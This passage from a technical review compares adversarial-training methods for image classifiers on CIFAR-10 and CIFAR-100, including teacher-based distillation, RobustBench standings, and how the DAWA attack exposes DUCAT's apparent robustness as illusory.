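Joint Distillation avoids that loss, but the second teacher adds little. The CIFAR-10 figures for IBD and Joint Distillation come from different training settings, because Takahashi and colleagues chose the better of two set-ups for each method. With the same settings, the clean teacher raised clean accuracy by about 0.8 points, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.1 points in one set-up and fell by 0.4 in the other. Lowering IBD's $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.85, without a second teacher, raised its harmonic mean to 64.19, slightly above Joint Distillation's best of 64.16. The second teacher also makes training take about 1.5 times as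 long.

The harmonic mean can also rise when robustness falls, though it is stricter than the plain average. Near these CIFAR-100 results, one point of robust accuracy changes the harmonic mean about as much as four points of clean accuracy. Joint Distillation's harmonic mean on CIFAR-100 is 0.03 higher than IBD's because its accuracy is 1.2 points higher on clean images and only 0.25 points lower under AutoAttack.

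Takahashi and colleagues found the clean teacher more useful for larger students. On CIFAR-10, with a student of 21 million parameters, Joint Distillation had 1.2 points more clean accuracy than IBD and 0.2 points less robust accuracy. With a student of one million parameters, its clean accuracy was 0.7 points higher than IBD's and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.7 points lower. This pattern agrees with Zhou and Pei's claim about network size, but the differences are small.

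They also tried adding B-MTARD's balancing rules to Joint Distillation. Clean accuracy rose from 84.02% to 86.77%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.89% to 47.14%. Their formula matches each teacher's entropy to the student's instead of the other teacher's, so this was not an exact test of B-MTARD's rules. Still, the result suggests that balancing the teachers gives the clean one much more influence than its 10% weight in Joint Distillation, which makes the student much less robust.

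## The methods compared under the same attacks

All the methods described so far attack a network while it trains and change some of the targets it learns from. They differ in where those targets come from and in how much computation the second network adds to training.

| Method | Who supplies the target | Input to that network | Form of the target | Frozen or learning | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
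| TRADES | The network itself | Clean image | Soft label | Learning | None |
| LBGAT | Clean network | Clean image | Logits | Learning | A small network trained alongside |
| HAT | Clean network | Attacked image | Hard label | Frozen | A conventional training run and the helper examples |
| LTD, CKTAT | Clean network | Clean image | Soft label | Frozen | A conventional training run |
| Al-Najjar and colleagues' method | Clean network | Clean image | Logits or soft label | Frozen | A conventional training run |
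| ARD, IAD, RSLAD | Robust network | Clean image | Soft label | Frozen | An adversarial training run |
| AdaAD | Robust network | Clean and attacked images | Soft label | Frozen | An adversarial training run and much slower attacks |
| PeerAiD | Peer trained on the student's attacks | Attacked image | Soft label | Learning | A second network trained alongside |
| B-MTARD | A clean and a robust network | Clean image for one, attacked for the other | Soft labels | Frozen | A conventional and an adversarial training run |
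| ADR | Average of the network's own weights | Clean image | Soft label mixed with the hard one | Learning | One extra pass per batch |

The computation a teacher adds depends mainly on whether it is robust. Al-Najjar and colleagues chose a clean teacher partly because a robust one takes about ten times as much computation to train. With the usual ten-step attack, training a clean teacher with the same architecture as the student, for the same number of epochs, adds roughly 9% to the total, while training a robust teacher of the same size doubles it. Developers can avoid training a robust teacher by downloading one of the robust networks that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) distribute with *RobustBench*, although the most robust of these can be poor teachers for small students.

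### Other groups' reruns of HAT, LBGAT and TRADES

Two papers, Al-Najjar et al. and Zhou and Pei, tested both HAT and TRADES under AutoAttack. Al-Najjar et al. used ResNet-18s, and Zhou and Pei apparently did too. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10, Al-Najjar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Zhou and Pei | CIFAR-100, Al-Najjar and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Zhou and Pei |
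|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.96 / 47.17 | 83.92 / 43.77 | 56.41 / 22.49 | 57.42 / 21.77 |
| TRADES | 84.09 / 50.26 | 82.40 / 48.72 | 57.23 / 23.83 | 55.23 / 23.91 |
| HAT | 85.45 / 49.68 | 82.54 / 50.10 | 58.39 / 23.78 | 59.19 / 23.42 |
| LBGAT | – | 78.93 / 42.68 | – | 51.24 / 20.22 |
| LTD, from clean starting weights | – | 81.20 / 50.56 | – | 54.23 / 25.01 |

On CIFAR-10, Al-Najjar and colleagues found HAT 1.4 points better than TRADES on clean images and 0.6 points worse under AutoAttack. Zhou and Pei found almost no difference on clean images and put HAT 1.4 points ahead under AutoAttack. Most of the disagreement under AutoAttack comes from TRADES, whose robust accuracy differs by 1.5 points between the two tests, while HAT's differs by only 0.4. Lee and Chung reported an even lower figure for TRADES, 46.46%, with the same network and dataset. The three TRADES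 results span 3.8 points, far more than the gap between HAT and TRADES in either test.

Training recipes probably account for much of that range. Al-Najjar and colleagues trained every method for 100 epochs with the same learning rate schedule, picked the best checkpoint on validation images and averaged three runs. They report that the baselines did better under this recipe than in previously published results. Zhou and Pei report neither their training settings nor repeated runs. Their 43.77% for plain adversarial training is close to what Zi and colleagues and Wu and colleagues measured after the last epoch, when robust overfitting had already lowered robust accuracy. Some of Zhou and Pei's baselines may therefore not come from the best checkpoint.

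The two groups may also have run slightly different versions of HAT. Zhou and Pei describe the helper label as the highest-scoring class other than the correct one, so it is always wrong, whereas the usual formula sometimes gives the correct label. An always-wrong label should pull the decision boundary further in, which would favour clean accuracy over robustness. This difference therefore doesn't explain why HAT was more robust in their test.

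Some of the smaller differences between methods could be due to run-to-run variation. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Alignment* that, over three runs with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack varied by ±0.37 points for plain adversarial training and ±0.17 for TRADES. If these are standard deviations, two three-run averages can easily differ by half a point by chance, and two single runs by 0.8. HAT's 0.6-point deficit to TRADES in Al-Najjar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test is therefore borderline, and its 0.05-point deficit on CIFAR-100 is too small to show a difference. HAT's clean accuracy gains of 1.4 and 1.2 points are more likely to be real.

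Even a real gain of that size may not require a helper. When Zhang and colleagues lowered $\beta$ slightly in TRADES, clean accuracy rose by about as much, with a small loss of robustness. Al-Najjar and colleagues ran TRADES only at $\beta = 5$, and their CIFAR-10 result for HAT is about what TRADES might achieve at a slightly lower setting. HAT does better on CIFAR-100, where it raised clean accuracy with no measurable loss of robustness. Running TRADES at several values of $\beta$ would show whether HAT is more robust than TRADES at the same clean accuracy.

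In Zhou and Pei's test, LBGAT trails TRADES under AutoAttack by 6.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 on CIFAR-100, which is too much to blame on chance. It is also worse on clean images. Cui and colleagues had found LBGAT slightly ahead with a WRN-34-10, so network size could plausibly explain the difference. But Zhou and Pei's result comes from one group's implementation, and their PGD scores for LBGAT were inconsistent. A poor choice of settings can't be ruled out unless a second group repeats the test.

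### The teacher's effect beside data, size and weight averaging

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained HAT with extra images, which allows a better-controlled test of the helper. They followed the set-up of *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), which adds images from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Rebuffi's method as essentially TRADES with added data. So when the architecture and generated images are the same, the difference between the two methods' results should come mainly from HAT's helper term and its choice of $\beta$.

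The table compares that difference with the effects of other changes. The figures for HAT, generated data and network size come from Croce and colleagues and from Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli. The LBGAT figures come from Cui and colleagues, and those for two teachers come from Wang, Ye and colleagues.

| Change | Dataset and network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT's helper, with generated images | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | +3.3 | +0.4 |
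| HAT's helper, with generated images | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| HAT's helper, with generated images | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | +4.6 | +0.4 |
| HAT's helper, with extra real images | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| LBGAT's clean network, added to AWP | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Two teachers, added to weight averaging | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| More and better generated images | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | +5.1 | +6.6 |
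| About seven times as many parameters | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | +0.8 | +3.4 |

The best evidence for HAT comes from the small networks. Clean accuracy rose by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, and robust accuracy didn't fall. Lowering $\beta$ in TRADES would have reduced robustness somewhat. The gain shrinks with a larger network, and on CIFAR-100 it seems to disappear. There, HAT's WRN-34-10 reached 62.21% clean accuracy and 31.16% under AutoAttack, while Rebuffi's slightly smaller WRN-28-10 reached 62.41% and 32.06%.

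The row for real images compares HAT with *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), by Gowal's group. HAT is slightly less robust, which Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli attribute to the group's use of labelled images it had not released.

None of the second networks adds as much robust accuracy as more data or a larger network does. The row for generated images compares Rebuffi's network with one of the same architecture from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Zekai Wang and colleagues, 2023), and part of the 6.6-point gain may come from longer training. HAT's small CIFAR-10 network rose from 49.08% under AutoAttack without extra data to 57.09% with generated images. But the repository's example command for training with extra data also runs for 400 epochs instead of 50, averages the weights and smooths the labels,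 so the images account for only part of the gain.

Weight averaging probably explains most of the robustness of Chen and colleagues' two-teacher recipe. Dong and colleagues' rerun had not settled whether it did. In Wang, Ye and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, weight averaging without a teacher reaches 83.50% clean accuracy and 49.89% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.06% and 49.82% with both teachers. On CIFAR-100, both figures are less than 0.2 points lower with the teachers. Wang, Ye and colleagues took the best available figure for each method from several papers and their own runs, so the training settings may differ, but the teachers' effect on robustness appears very small.

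*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) used the most data. Its WRN-94-16, trained with 300 million generated images, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Its WRN-82-8 reaches 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for Zekai Wang's WRN-70-16, which has more than three times as many parameters. A conventionally trained WRN-28-10 in the same tables has 94.78% clean accuracy. With enough data and a large enough network, adversarial training therefore comes within about a point of that clean accuracy without a teacher's soft labels.

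Generating data takes a lot of computing time, however. Wang, Liu and colleagues estimate that plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 takes about 4 hours on a consumer graphics card, while training a diffusion model on the same images can take 30 hours on a data-centre processor. They add that downloading someone else's generated images works for standard benchmarks but not for a new application with its own data. A clean teacher needs only one conventional training run, so it may still be worthwhile where generated data is impractical.

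### Standings on RobustBench

Croce and colleagues rank networks by robust accuracy. The next table gives standings among their downloadable networks, based on a 2025 copy of the list with 76 networks for CIFAR-10 and 38 for CIFAR-100. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and rank.

| Method and network | Extra images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled KL, WRN-28-10 | Generated | 92.16 / 67.73 (9th) | 73.85 / 39.18 (4th) |
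| HAT, WRN-34-10 | Real | 91.47 / 62.83 (21st) | – |
| HAT, WRN-28-10 | Generated | 88.16 / 60.97 (28th) | – |
| HAT, PreActResNet-18 | Generated | 86.86 / 57.09 (48th) | 61.50 / 28.88 (29th) |
| Decoupled KL, WRN-34-10 | None | 85.31 / 57.09 (49th) | 65.76 / 31.91 (17th) |
| LTD, WRN-34-10 | None | 85.21 / 56.94 (50th) | 64.07 / 30.59 (24th) |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | None | 84.92 / 53.08 (64th) | – |
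| LBGAT, WRN-34-10 | None | 88.22 / 52.86 (65th) | 70.25 / 27.16 (34th) |
| LBGAT with AWP, WRN-34-10 | None | – | 62.99 / 31.20 (19th) |

The ranks mostly reflect which methods used extra images. Decoupled KL ranks highest of these methods, but Zekai Wang's WRN-28-10, which doesn't use that loss, scores only about 0.4 points lower under AutoAttack on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, Wang's network also has slightly higher clean accuracy.

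The ranking also does not account for clean accuracy. LBGAT is one place below TRADES on CIFAR-10, although it classifies 3.3 points more clean images correctly. Their order on robust accuracy depends on which measurement of TRADES one uses. Cui and colleagues reported LBGAT 0.22 points ahead under AutoAttack, but RobustBench's higher figure for TRADES puts LBGAT 0.22 points behind.

Some of the highest entries use a clean network differently. *MixedNUTS* (2024) combines the outputs of a clean ResNet-152 and a robust WRN-70-16 at classification time, instead of training one on targets from the other. On CIFAR-100 the combination has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% under AutoAttack, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for Zekai Wang's WRN-70-16. It gains almost eight points on clean images and loses less than one under attack, a better trade-off than with any teacher in the table above. But the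 user has to run both networks on every image. The clean network must also be unusually accurate, since the combination's clean accuracy is higher than the 78.76% of Cui and colleagues' conventionally trained WRN-34-10.

AutoAttack alone doesn't always determine these rankings. RobustBench lists a network from *MeanSparse* (2024) at 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, above the Bartoldson network. An attack adapted to that defence lowered the figure to 73.10%, so the Bartoldson network was still first in April 2026. This is why RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each network by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

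### Similar gains without a teacher

Several methods are designed to get the same gains with one network. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) combines simple and complex image augmentations, each with its own batch normalisation layers. In Croce and colleagues' tables, its WRN-34-10 has 88.71% clean accuracy and 57.81% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. It beats LBGAT by half a point on clean images and five points under attack, with the same architecture and no extra data. On CIFAR-100 it has 68.75% clean accuracy and 31.85% under AutoAttack, both higher than LBGAT with AWP.

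Wang, Liu and colleagues reported a much larger improvement with DUCAT, which gives every class a "dummy" partner so that the network no longer has to put clean and attacked images in the same class. A network for ten classes has twenty outputs. In the last epochs of training, a clean photograph of a dog is labeled 75% "dog" and 25% "dummy dog", while the attacked version is labeled 100% "dummy dog". When the finished network predicts a dummy class, the program replaces it with the corresponding real one. Training takes about 13% longer on average. On CIFAR-10, adding DUCAT to plain adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%.

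In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the robustness was an illusion. AutoAttack tries to make any other output exceed the one for the correct class, and the correct class's dummy partner is the easiest to raise. Suppose an attack on a dog photograph produces logits of 2 for dog, 5 for dummy dog and 3 for cat. AutoAttack counts this as a success and stops, but the program turns "dummy dog" back into "dog", so the image counts as robust. A real success requires an output for another class to exceed both dog outputs.

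Yu and colleagues' attack therefore pushes down both outputs at once. It multiplies the loss for the real class by $\alpha$ and the loss for its dummy partner by $1-\alpha$, where

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

Here $z_y$ and $z_{y+K}$ are the two logits, and $c$ sets how sharply the attack concentrates on the larger one. Roughly the best setting against DUCAT with plain adversarial training is $c = 2$, which gives a real class 88% of the weight when its logit is 1 higher than its partner's.

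| Dataset and base method | AutoAttack, without DUCAT | AutoAttack, with DUCAT | DAWA, with DUCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-100, plain adversarial training | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 17.33% |

In every row, DUCAT leaves the network less robust than the base method alone. It does raise clean accuracy, but plain adversarial training can also do that by giving up robustness.

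Wang, Liu and colleagues had considered an attacker who knows about the dummy classes. They assumed that a white-box attacker would not know about the final replacement step, but conceded that repeated queries could reveal which classes belong together. They also tried attacks aimed at a randomly chosen class, which did less harm than ordinary ones. As with defensive distillation, the tests did not include an attack built for this defence. LBGAT and HAT have one output per class and no replacement step, so this weakness doesn't affect their results.

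In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues studied training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can push across the decision boundary. Reducing the perturbation of these images to a tenth during training barely changed the final network's robustness and improved its clean accuracy. Reducing it for the other images made the network much less robust. This fits Liang and colleagues' argument that the full budget is too large for images near the boundary.

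Their method, RAAT, keeps the smaller perturbation for those images and adds a consistency term. The trainer makes two augmented versions of an image, attacks both and blends the results. The consistency term encourages the network's output for this blend to match the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked versions. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack, 0.8 and 1.2 points above plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 2.0 and 0.6 points. In Al-Najjar and colleagues' tests, HAT's gains over plain adversarial training were 0.5 and 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100. The two methods therefore seem roughly comparable.

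Wang, Ye and colleagues rank RAAT above HAT on CIFAR-100, but they took HAT's 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% robust accuracy from earlier publications. HAT appears to lose 1.3 points of robustness when compared with their own plain baseline of 25.02%, whereas it gained 1.3 points in Al-Najjar and colleagues' test, which used one recipe for both methods. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* also copies its HAT figures and leaves out LBGAT, so neither paper newly tests HAT or LBGAT. Zhou and Pei also report exactly 59.19% clean accuracy for HAT on CIFAR-100, so they may have copied that figure too.

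### Small images, one kind of perturbation and one budget

Nearly all this evidence comes from images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. Chen and Lee tested LTD on ImageNet, but Croce and colleagues' ImageNet table has no entry for LBGAT, HAT or decoupled KL. The leading networks in that table include transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The best has 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% accuracy under attack at a budget of 4/255. Whether a clean teacher would help such a network is an open question.

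The usual budget limits the change to each pixel separately. Another common measure, the $\ell_2$ norm, limits the total size of the change, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. With generated data and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, HAT's PreActResNet-18 has 90.57% clean accuracy and 76.15% robust accuracy, and Rebuffi's has 90.33% and 75.86%. HAT's advantage on clean images is 0.2 points, compared with 3.3 under the usual budget.

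Robustness to small attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to ordinary changes in an image. In an example from Croce and colleagues, a conventionally trained network classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly through heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, though. The comparisons of HAT and LBGAT described here cover only clean and attacked images, so they don't show whether a second network makes a robust classifier better or worse in fog.
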